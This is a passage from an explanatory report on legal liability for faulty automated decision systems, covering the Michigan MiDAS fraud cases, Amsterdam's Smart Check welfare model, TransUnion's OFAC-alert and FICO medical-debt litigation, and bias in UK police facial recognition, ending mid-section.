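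Four years later, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result on a narrower set of facts. By then the district court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, and had dismissed all the officials except Geskey and Moffett-Massey. Evidence showed that the agency had accused each of the four remaining plaintiffs after their benefits ended, had sent notices offering an appeal, and had taken money only months or years later. Two of the three judges held that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. They granted both officials immunity, but called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

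Judge Alice Batchelder dissented, arguing that the plaintiffs lost their rights when the agency issued its findings and imposed the penalties, so notice and a hearing had to come first. Her view fits better with how the system worked, since a default finding created a debt that grew unless the accused person discovered it in time. The majority's strongest reply was that the notices gave people 30 days to object before the debt became final.

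Under the majority's reasoning, an official's knowledge of an error helps a claimant much less than it would in a negligence case. Qualified immunity depends on how clear the law was, and an official's awareness that the system was usually wrong does not settle that. Geskey's testimony about his ignored advice might have helped to prove carelessness, but it could not make up for the lack of precedent.

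The Constitution mostly restricts governments, so a private company can usually avoid a due process claim. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), however, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the vendors FAST and CSG were so entwined with the agency that the plaintiffs could sue them as state actors. The vendors' employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to an agency manager. Lawson had earlier rejected FAST's defence that it had only done what the state told it to. The 2023 immunity ruling covered only the two officials, and the claims against the vendors were still pending.

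In 2024 the two companies settled for $120,000 and $60,000. The total averages $45,000 for each of the four plaintiffs before legal fees, but it is less than half of one percent of the $47 million that Gilman gives as the price of MiDAS.

The total was probably low mainly because so few plaintiffs were left. The district court had refused to certify a class, partly because each person's claim depended on individual facts, such as which notices he or she had seen. Another accused claimant, Suzette Heathcote, tried to join a month later and seek a class action again, but the courts ruled that she had waited too long. The companies also had real arguments for trial, since the agency had controlled the logic trees, CSG had recommended human review, and witnesses disagreed over whether FAST had helped to write the forms.

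### What the state paid

The state paid the larger sums. A separate federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in 2017 with an agreement to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings. That year Michigan also passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings and cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the benefits to 100%.

*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* went further by seeking damages. The claimants sued the agency itself in state court under the due process guarantee of Michigan's constitution. Qualified immunity did not block the suit because it protects individual officials. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could recover money for such a violation. The case settled for $20 million, and a court approved the agreement in January 2024. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty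 Automated System Finally Settled*, about 3,000 people, who had waited nearly nine years, were to share the settlement and would receive more than the agency had wrongly demanded from them.

A later case, *Saunders*, concerns people who had to repay benefits before the agency had resolved their appeals. Gilman reports a $55 million settlement that was awaiting approval in April 2025. Even without that settlement, the refunds and the *Bauserman* settlement total more than 200 times what the two vendors paid.

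These payments did not reach everyone. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it treated the findings against them as final whether or not they were correct. The state is also replacing MiDAS, at an estimated cost of $78 million.

Governments also paid for two larger scandals abroad. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged annual income over fortnights, much as MiDAS did, and used the results to allege welfare debts. The government agreed in 2020 to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because its algorithm associated ethnic minorities with risk. The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021. Gilman reports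 that the state promised victims up to €30,000 each but was slow to pay. By comparison, the *Bauserman* settlement averages less than $7,000 a person.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The Dutch scandal was recent when Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Unlike MiDAS, it was a learned model. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year.

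No one could lose a benefit because of a Smart Check flag alone. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. An unnecessary investigation could still be distressing, because officials may demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

The city first had to decide how to measure bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model on several measures, and they point in different directions:

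| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

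The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants by the third. Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, though another city could have defended choosing a different measure.

Next, the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, who showed a different bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

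### What retraining fixed and what it broke

The city retrained the model on reweighted data, so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to cases where a Western national's application had deserved investigation or a non-Western national's had not, and less weight to the rest.

In a common version of the technique, each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants deserved investigation, the expected number in each group would be 50. Each of the 40 Western cases therefore gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each of the 60 non-Western cases gets a weight of 50/60, or about 0.83. In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict who deserves investigation, and neither do facts that merely stand in for it.

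On the test data, this gave the two nationality groups almost the same share of wrong flags, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and the model became more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which Lighthouse found later.

Amsterdam then tried the new version on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Sources differ on the months, but the trial had ended by September. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than before, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate.

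The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may have been chance, because the groups being compared within the 1,600 applications were fairly small.

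The failed pilot shows that a good result on old data is weak evidence that retraining has fixed an error, especially when the developer has adjusted the model to do well on one measure. It does not show that retraining is useless. A deployer that retrains to correct a known error should therefore keep the new version's decisions provisional until it has results from live use. Amsterdam did most of this, which is why it discovered the problem within months. Retraining also could not fix the labels, which recorded caseworkers' past judgements that the city admitted were partly subjective.

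The team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project instead. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the city's cost estimate as €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

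In March 2022, before the first bias results, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had urged the city to stop. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was less comfortable with the decision to abandon it, because applications went back to the caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

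## Credit: false terrorist-list alerts and outdated mortgage scores

TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States, told lenders that ordinary people matched names on a government sanctions list. It could usually have avoided this mistake by comparing dates of birth, and juries twice punished it for the error. An error in the credit scores used by mortgage lenders has been much harder to fix. The scores overstated the risk of people with medical debt, and replacing them has taken more than a decade. No court appears to have held anyone liable for that error.

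### Matching people by name alone

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others that Americans may not do business with. A lender that deals with someone on the list risks heavy fines. In 2002 TransUnion began selling OFAC Advisor, a credit report add-on that reported a "match" when an applicant's name resembled one on the list. A vendor called Accuity compared the names. TransUnion sent Accuity only the applicant's name, even when it had other details.

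TransUnion explained that a name was the only item in every entry on the list. But many entries also gave a date of birth, which it could have checked. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in a 2020 opinion reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020) that the company used at least one further identifier for all its other data, such as tax liens. A date check would have let few listed people through, since a trafficker who could lie about his date of birth could also lie about his name.

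Sandra Cortez went to buy a car in Colorado in March 2005 with a very good credit score of about 760. TransUnion reported to the dealer that her name matched the OFAC database. The listed woman was Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971, whereas Cortez was born in Chicago in 1944. Staff told Cortez they would have to check with the FBI, and she spent hours at the dealership before she got the car that evening.

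She contacted TransUnion four times. In one reply, the company said it could not tell what she wanted and would treat her request as frivolous unless she explained it. In another, it said her report contained no alert. TransUnion left the alerts out of the copies it sent to consumers, but lenders still saw them, and so did a landlord in June 2006. TransUnion's policy was never to reinvestigate an OFAC alert.

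### The duty of maximum possible accuracy

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a credit bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in its reports on individuals. *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (McKee, 2010), a decision of the Third Circuit federal appeals court, sets out what a claimant must prove. The report must have contained inaccurate information because the bureau lacked reasonable procedures, and that information must have injured the claimant. Courts decide what was reasonable much as they would under Learned Hand's formula.

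The Act therefore does not impose strict liability, but it requires more than literal truth. McKee cites an earlier case in which a report described a woman as "involved" in a credit card scam when she had been one of its victims. In Cortez's case, TransUnion argued that "match" meant only "possible match". The court said the jury could read the word as the dealer had, as a statement about Cortez herself.

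TransUnion also argued that it had merely passed on the government's list, that Accuity stored the data, and that its contract made lenders solely responsible for acting on an alert and forbade them to refuse credit on that basis alone. The court rejected all three arguments. Cortez had asked TransUnion to stop associating the list with her, not to change the list. A bureau could not escape its duties by having another company hold the data, and a private contract could not alter federal law. A deployer that buys its matching software from another company is therefore still responsible under the Act for what it reports.

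The jury found that TransUnion had been negligent about accuracy and had wilfully broken the law by failing to show Cortez the alerts, reinvestigate them and note that she disputed them. It awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The Third Circuit upheld the reduced award in August 2010, though it was troubled by the judge's reasons for the cut.

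The $50,000 was mostly for distress. Cortez had obtained the car and later rented the apartment, so under ordinary negligence law she would probably have recovered little or nothing. The Act provides a remedy for many wrongly flagged people, who would usually have none without it.

By the time of the trial, TransUnion had blocked the alert for anyone named Sandra Cortez and for several similar names. This narrow exception ended the error for Cortez, who had sued, but not for people with other names.

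### What TransUnion changed before Ramirez

Treasury officials wrote to TransUnion in October 2010 that they were still hearing from people harmed by false alerts. They warned that a product without "rudimentary checks" could cause more confusion than clarity. The next month, TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match" and began requiring first and last names to match exactly. According to the Ninth Circuit, the false positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%.

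This small change brought a large improvement. It came within three months of the appeal ruling, but more than five years after Cortez first complained. The software still did not compare birth dates, which would have been the obvious repair. TransUnion asked Accuity for further improvements, which arrived only in 2013. If the 0.5% refers to everyone whose name was checked, one person in 200 still received a false alert. Very few people who apply for a car loan are on a sanctions list, and TransUnion produced no evidence that any of the alerts it had sold was correct.

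In February 2011 a Nissan dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez, saying he was on "a terrorist list". The dealer's credit report on him carried a terrorist-list alert, even though it showed that he was born in 1976 and the two listed men were born in 1951 and the 1960s. His wife bought the car instead. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit report, it sent him a copy without the alert. A separate letter, dated the next day, told him that he was a potential match but did not explain how to dispute the match. He cancelled a family holiday abroad.

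TransUnion sent similar letters to 8,184 other people between January and July 2011. Ramirez sued on behalf of all of them in 2012. A jury found three wilful violations: careless matching, incomplete disclosure, and failure to send a summary of rights with the letter. It awarded each of the 8,185 class members $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per person, four times the statutory damages, which brought the total to about $40 million.

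### How an earlier judgment bears on wilfulness

Whether a violation was wilful largely determines what a class action under the Act is worth. A person harmed by a negligent violation must prove actual loss, but a person harmed by a wilful one can recover between $100 and $1,000 without that proof, plus punitive damages. Wilful violations include reckless ones, in which the defendant ran a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than mere carelessness would involve.

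The jury in *Ramirez* found name-only matching wilful, while the *Cortez* jury had found it negligent. The main difference was that TransUnion had by then lost *Cortez*. The Ninth Circuit, quoted in a National Law Review article, said the Third Circuit's 2010 decision in *Cortez* gave the company much of the guidance it needed, but it kept using "problematic matching technology" despite the warning. Its slightly better matching did not excuse it, since the Third Circuit had specifically mentioned checking birth dates.

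A prior judgment is strong evidence of wilfulness but is not required. Cortez won punitive damages although no appeals court had decided whether the Act covered OFAC alerts. In *Ramirez*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2017) accordingly held that a claimant need not show a violation of clearly established law. Unlike Michigan's unemployment officials, a private credit bureau has no qualified immunity, but a reasonable reading of an ambiguous provision can still defeat a claim of wilfulness.

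### Who could sue

TransUnion's most successful argument was about standing, the rule that a claimant in federal court must have suffered a real injury. Of the 8,185 class members, only 1,853 had a report sent to a potential lender during those seven months. The Ninth Circuit let all 8,185 recover, reasoning that TransUnion had exposed them to a serious risk by keeping false reports ready to send.

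The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the 1,853 had suffered a harm much like defamation. The other 6,332 could not recover damages in federal court because nobody had seen the false statement about them. Only Ramirez had standing on the two claims over the mailings. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh reasoned that no other class member had shown that they even opened the letters.

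At the Ninth Circuit's rates, 1,853 people would have received about $9.1 million. The case settled in 2022 for a reported $9 million, less than a sixth of the jury's award.

Later courts have applied the rule strictly. The *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025) describes a Fourth Circuit case about an OFAC alert in a report on a prospective tenant. The court required proof that a third party had read and understood the misleading information, whether or not it led to a rejection. A wrongly flagged person will often have trouble getting this proof from a landlord. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Ramirez*, noted that state courts might still hear such claims, since the federal rule does not bind them.

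The majority fairly noted that an unseen error does less harm than a published one. But TransUnion could not know which reports a lender would request next, so it owed the 1,853 the same precaution as everyone else. When most wrongly flagged people cannot claim damages, the expected damages understate the value of repairing the system early. In 2020, before the ruling, another claimant sued TransUnion over the same product, alleging that it still matched on first and last names alone, according to the National Law Review.

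### Medical debt and the older FICO scores

The second error was in a learned model, a credit score, which estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. Mortgage lenders had long used old versions of the score sold by the company FICO, known together as Classic FICO. These versions treat a hospital bill sent to a debt collector much like any other debt in collection, and keep counting it after the patient pays. But people can incur medical debt through bad luck, or because an insurer and a hospital disagree about who owes what.

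In May 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a study of about five million anonymised credit records. It took people's scores from September 2011 and tracked their payments for two years, comparing people whose debts in collection were mostly medical with others who had the same score. The medical-debt group fell behind less often, at about the rate of people who scored 10 points higher. Those who had paid off their medical collections fell behind at the rate of people who scored 16 to 22 points higher.

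These are group averages, so they do not show how inaccurate any one borrower's score was. The study also tested a commercial score on general credit performance, not each FICO version used for mortgages. It is still good evidence of a recurring error, and anyone choosing a score for mortgages had reason to check for it.

A credit score that is 10 points too low can make a mortgage more expensive because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, charge fees that depend on score bands. Most bands in recent price grids are 20 points wide, so if borrowers are spread evenly within a band, a 10-point error puts half of them in the band below. If the fee for that band is higher by 0.375% of the loan, the error adds $1,125 to the cost of a $300,000 mortgage.

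Better models were soon available. VantageScore, a company owned by the three credit bureaus, released a version in 2013 that ignored paid collections. FICO 9, announced in 2014, also ignored them and gave unpaid medical debt less weight. VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, the two scores now replacing Classic FICO, kept this lighter treatment, and VantageScore later stopped counting medical collections altogether. Almost all of the delay therefore came from getting a whole market to adopt the new models, rather than from retraining them.

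### What changing the score required

A lender that wanted to sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to supply a Classic FICO score, so it could not just replace that score with a newer one. The two companies used Classic FICO in their pricing and eligibility rules, mortgage insurers used it too, and investors used it to predict how many borrowers in a pool of loans would default or repay early. A score of 700 on a new model does not necessarily indicate the same risk as 700 on the old one, so all of these users needed past data on how the new scores would have performed.

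Dodd Frank Update traces the replacement to a 2018 law that required standards for validating credit scores. In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies, approved both new models. The ABA Banking Journal reported at the time that the agency expected the change to take multiple years. The first target date was early 2024, but according to HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast*, objections from the industry and Congress delayed it to late 2025, a date that also passed.

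VantageScore 4.0 came first, with a limited rollout to 21 lenders announced in April 2026 (MBA NewsLink, *Breaking Advocacy Update*). In September, the FHFA opened it to every lender that sells loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. That month, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore (Liezel Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). By late November, VantageScore's share of the mortgage securitization market had passed 20% (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

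FICO 10T is further behind. In July 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released past FICO 10T scores for loans they had acquired since 2013. Lenders are now testing those data while the two companies update their underwriting software, loan delivery systems, pricing and rules for mortgage insurers. *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) lists a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028, and broad use in September 2028, when Classic FICO is to retire. The FHFA calls these dates targets. If it meets them, Classic FICO will have remained in use for more than 14 years after the CFPB's study.

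The new scores also hurt some borrowers. A loan originator with 23 years' experience said that people with long credit histories, herself included, could score lower on VantageScore. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, by contrast, told Once's publication of borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that saves them thousands of dollars. Investors wanted years of data before accepting a replacement because comparisons like these don't show which score is right.

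The FHFA promoted the new models mainly because they included rent payments where available and encouraged competition with FICO, rather than because of how they treated medical debt. People with medical debt had to wait to benefit from a much larger project.

### Correcting the input instead

The credit bureaus reduced the error faster by changing what they reported. In July 2022 Equifax, Experian and TransUnion removed paid medical collections from credit reports and began waiting a year instead of six months before adding unpaid ones. In April 2023 they also removed medical collections that had started below $500. Classic FICO's formula stayed the same, but debts missing from a report could no longer lower the score.

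This change reached every lender at once, without any new software or price grids. It also removed paid debts, for which the CFPB had found the largest error. The CFPB estimated that the share of people with a medical collection on their report fell from about 14% in March 2022 to 5% in June 2023. Those who still had one owed larger unpaid debts, which the old score still penalized too heavily.

The study found that medical debts predict default less well than their weight in the score implied, but they still have some predictive value, so deleting them deprived lenders of a little information about some borrowers who really were riskier. The CFPB went further in January 2025 with a rule removing all medical debt from the reports lenders use, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that July. The bureaus' own policy is voluntary, so they could reverse it except where state law forbids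 reporting such debts.

As another interim measure, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have asked the FHFA to let them add points to the scores of applicants whose collections were mostly medical. The CFPB's researchers could tell medical collections from others in the credit records, so the information existed. This adjustment would have been cruder than a new model and would have needed its own testing, but the testing probably would not have taken ten years.

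### Liability for an approved but outdated score

A borrower who paid too much because of Classic FICO would struggle to hold anyone liable. The Fair Credit Reporting Act's accuracy duty covers false or misleading information, but the hospital bill was usually real, and the duty barely addresses how much weight a model should give a true fact. Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses caused by strangers. FICO had also released a better version, and a lender could reply that the companies buying its loans required the old one.

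The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, comes closer to imposing a duty to update. Its main regulation, Regulation B, sets the conditions for a scoring system to count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." The developer must have used accepted statistical methods and data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The creditor must periodically revalidate the system and adjust it as needed to keep it predictive. A creditor that buys a system must validate it against its own lending experience once it has enough.

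The regulation sets no timetable, but the official commentary asks creditors to review performance often enough to meet professional standards, for instance by comparing the actual delinquency rate in each score band with the predicted rate. A scoring system can pass that check while still overstating the risk of borrowers with medical debt. Suppose the predicted rate for a band is 5%. If the actual rate is 5.1% for 90% of its borrowers and 4% for the 10% with medical debt, the band's overall rate is 4.99%. The creditor would see a close match unless it examined borrowers with medical debt separately, which the rule does not expressly require.

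Failing revalidation also has limited consequences for a creditor. The definition matters mainly because a qualifying system may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, provided that it does not count old age against anyone. If a system no longer qualifies, the creditor can keep using it without age. Classic FICO does not use age anyway. Medical debt is not a protected characteristic, so a borrower would need to tie the error to one that is, such as race or sex, to have a claim under the Act.

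## Policing: a face-matching system kept in use after bias was found

British police could remove most of the bias in their face-matching software by raising one threshold. This was much quicker than replacing an outdated credit score, which took mortgage lenders years. Police chiefs ordered the change in autumn 2024 but reversed it the following month, after forces complained that the software was giving them too few suspects.

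### How police search for a face

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, including some of people whom police never charged. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, a trained operator can compare it with all of them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides this system to police forces, and the German company Cognitec developed the matching software. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month.

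The software scores each custody photograph for its similarity to the suspect and returns a ranked list of candidates. One setting limits the length of the list. Another, the threshold, sets the score a photograph must exceed to be included, so a search can return no candidates. The operator examines the candidates and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

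A false positive here harms someone whose old custody photograph happens to look like the suspect's picture, rather than the suspect.

### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the software. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, then searched for these volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

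In 3,513 searches, the collection included a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the collection had no photograph of the volunteer, so any candidate was wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold.

| | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
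|---|---|---|---|
| Correct person found, when present | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| False positive rate, all volunteers | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black suspects who are not in the database would return an innocent person about 55 times, compared with less than once for white suspects. At 0.85, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

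The gap at 0.80 is well established, but its exact size is uncertain. Critics often say the software is 100 times more likely to return a false match for some groups, but the standard error of the white false positive rate is as large as the rate itself, as one would expect if a single volunteer had caused all the white false positives. At 0.75, the Black rate is only about ten times the white rate, although far more innocent people of both groups appear in the results.

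These rates don't measure the share of candidates who are innocent or the chance that police will arrest the wrong person. Those depend on how often the real suspect is missing from the database and how well officers check the results, which the laboratory did not test. The volunteers' photographs were also generally good, and the test collection was about a hundredth the size of the national one. A larger collection contains more lookalikes, so the same threshold would probably produce more false positives in real use.

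One of the laboratory's findings helps the police. The test used similar numbers of men and women, but most people police arrest are men, for whom the software made fewer mistakes. At a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for people who were not in the collection returned a candidate. This fell to 13% when the laboratory adjusted the mix of suspects to match arrest figures.

### The higher threshold and its reversal

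Before the 2024 findings, Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and performance that varied between racial groups, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Their account of what followed draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces.

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its documents. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become of limited use. The council reversed the decision the next month.

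The fall to 14% is the police's main evidence that the higher threshold was too strict. The results lost both real suspects and innocent lookalikes, and the documents' figures do not separate the two. The laboratory's results don't explain so large a fall. If the threshold had gone from 0.80 to 0.90, and real searches had behaved like the tests, the share of searches with a possible match would have dropped only from 56% to about 51%. Even a move from 0.70 to 0.90 would have left it at about 32%. The fall was probably larger partly because real pictures of suspects are often poor, which lowers the scores of correct matches, and partly because the national database has many more lookalikes for the higher threshold to exclude.

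Police could have investigated this by rerunning old searches at both thresholds, using cases where they had since confirmed the suspect's identity. That would have shown how many real suspects the higher threshold missed. They could also have kept the higher threshold for most crimes and used the lower one for the most serious, where missing a suspect does the most harm.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary says that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites police inspectorate figures showing that UK police made 291,341 searches in the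 year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. These figures may not cover exactly the same searches as the 2024 figures, but they give no sign that police restored the higher threshold.

### When ministers and the regulator found out

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, the same month police chiefs reversed the change. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version that December.

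The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias much later. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, its deputy commissioner said the office had found out only the week before. She called it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Hanson, another Home Office minister, said in the answer *Biometrics* (2025) that the department briefed the ICO before publication. Both statements can be true, since the briefing came days before publication, about 20 months after the first findings.

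This silence may not have broken any law. British police must normally report a personal data breach to the ICO, but a breach means something like a leak or a loss of data, not a biased algorithm. Police must also consult the ICO before starting some high-risk processing, but they had been running face searches for about a decade. The delay still mattered, because the ICO can investigate police forces and order them to change how they handle data. If the ICO had known in autumn 2024, it could have questioned the lower threshold while police were deciding whether to restore it.

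The public learned of the bias only in December 2025. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* quotes the association of police and crime commissioners, the officials who then oversaw most forces, as saying the failures "were not shared with those communities affected".

### The defence that officers check every match

The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the software, make the decisions. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each examine a match and treat it as intelligence rather than evidence. The department says that these safeguards existed before the test and that police have since reissued the training and guidance.

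These checks must catch some errors, but they are weakest where the software is most likely to be wrong. In Allegheny County, screeners could check a wrong risk score against the records and the call itself. An operator checking a face match mostly has the same two pictures that the software compared, and the software picked the candidate because they looked like the suspect. The second check adds little unless the investigating officer looks for evidence other than resemblance, such as where the person was at the time.

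Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays The Guardian's account of the inspectorate's report, published in November 2026. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and others made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people.

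In a claim against South Wales Police, the error came from the human operator who reviewed the software's suggestions. One Pump Court's *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable* describes how the force searched its own facial recognition system for a man suspected of stalking. The software ranked the claimant, a Black man, 32nd among its suggestions, with a score of 37.3%, where 70% was considered reasonable. A firm threshold would have excluded him, but the operator picked him as a possible match. Police held him for about 13 hours before his solicitor asked to see the picture and saw at once that it was somebody else. The force accepted his settlement offer in November 2025.

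Nobody has published a reliable count of wrongful arrests from face matching. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported none from searches of the national database by November 2025. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones gave no number and referred to the coming inspection.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police had matched his custody photograph with security footage. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the clean-shaven suspect looked about ten years younger, with lighter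 skin and a different nose and mouth. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours.

His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him. They took no further action against him but kept the photograph. Deleting it would have prevented this match without any change to the software. The UK's biometrics commissioner raised concerns about such photographs in December 2024, and the inspectors later found that forces still held some they should have deleted.

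Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology. The force apologised for his distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful. It says that the investigating officers made their own visual comparison and that racial profiling did not influence them.

He is seeking damages from the force for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

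### The equality duty after Bridges

The leading British case on biased facial recognition is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in public places with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled for him on several grounds, including that the force had breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

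The court held that the force had broken the duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force, which could not hand its duty to somebody else. Having an officer check each match was not enough either, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

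For the national database, police had the kind of test that South Wales Police had lacked. Jones told Parliament in December 2025 that the Home Office had commissioned it so that forces could assure themselves they were meeting the duty. The duty continues after the test is done, and police must take the results into account when they choose a threshold.

The duty concerns how a public body reaches a decision and does not require police to choose the least biased setting. They could lawfully restore the lower threshold if they had properly weighed the discrimination against the suspects missed at the higher one. The police chiefs' documents mention both effects, which would help them in court. It would count against them if they had no estimate of how many real suspects the higher threshold missed, or had not considered a setting between the two.

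If a decision breaches the duty, a court can declare it unlawful or cancel it, but a person in Choudhury's position needs another ground to claim damages.

### What knowledge of the bias adds to a claim

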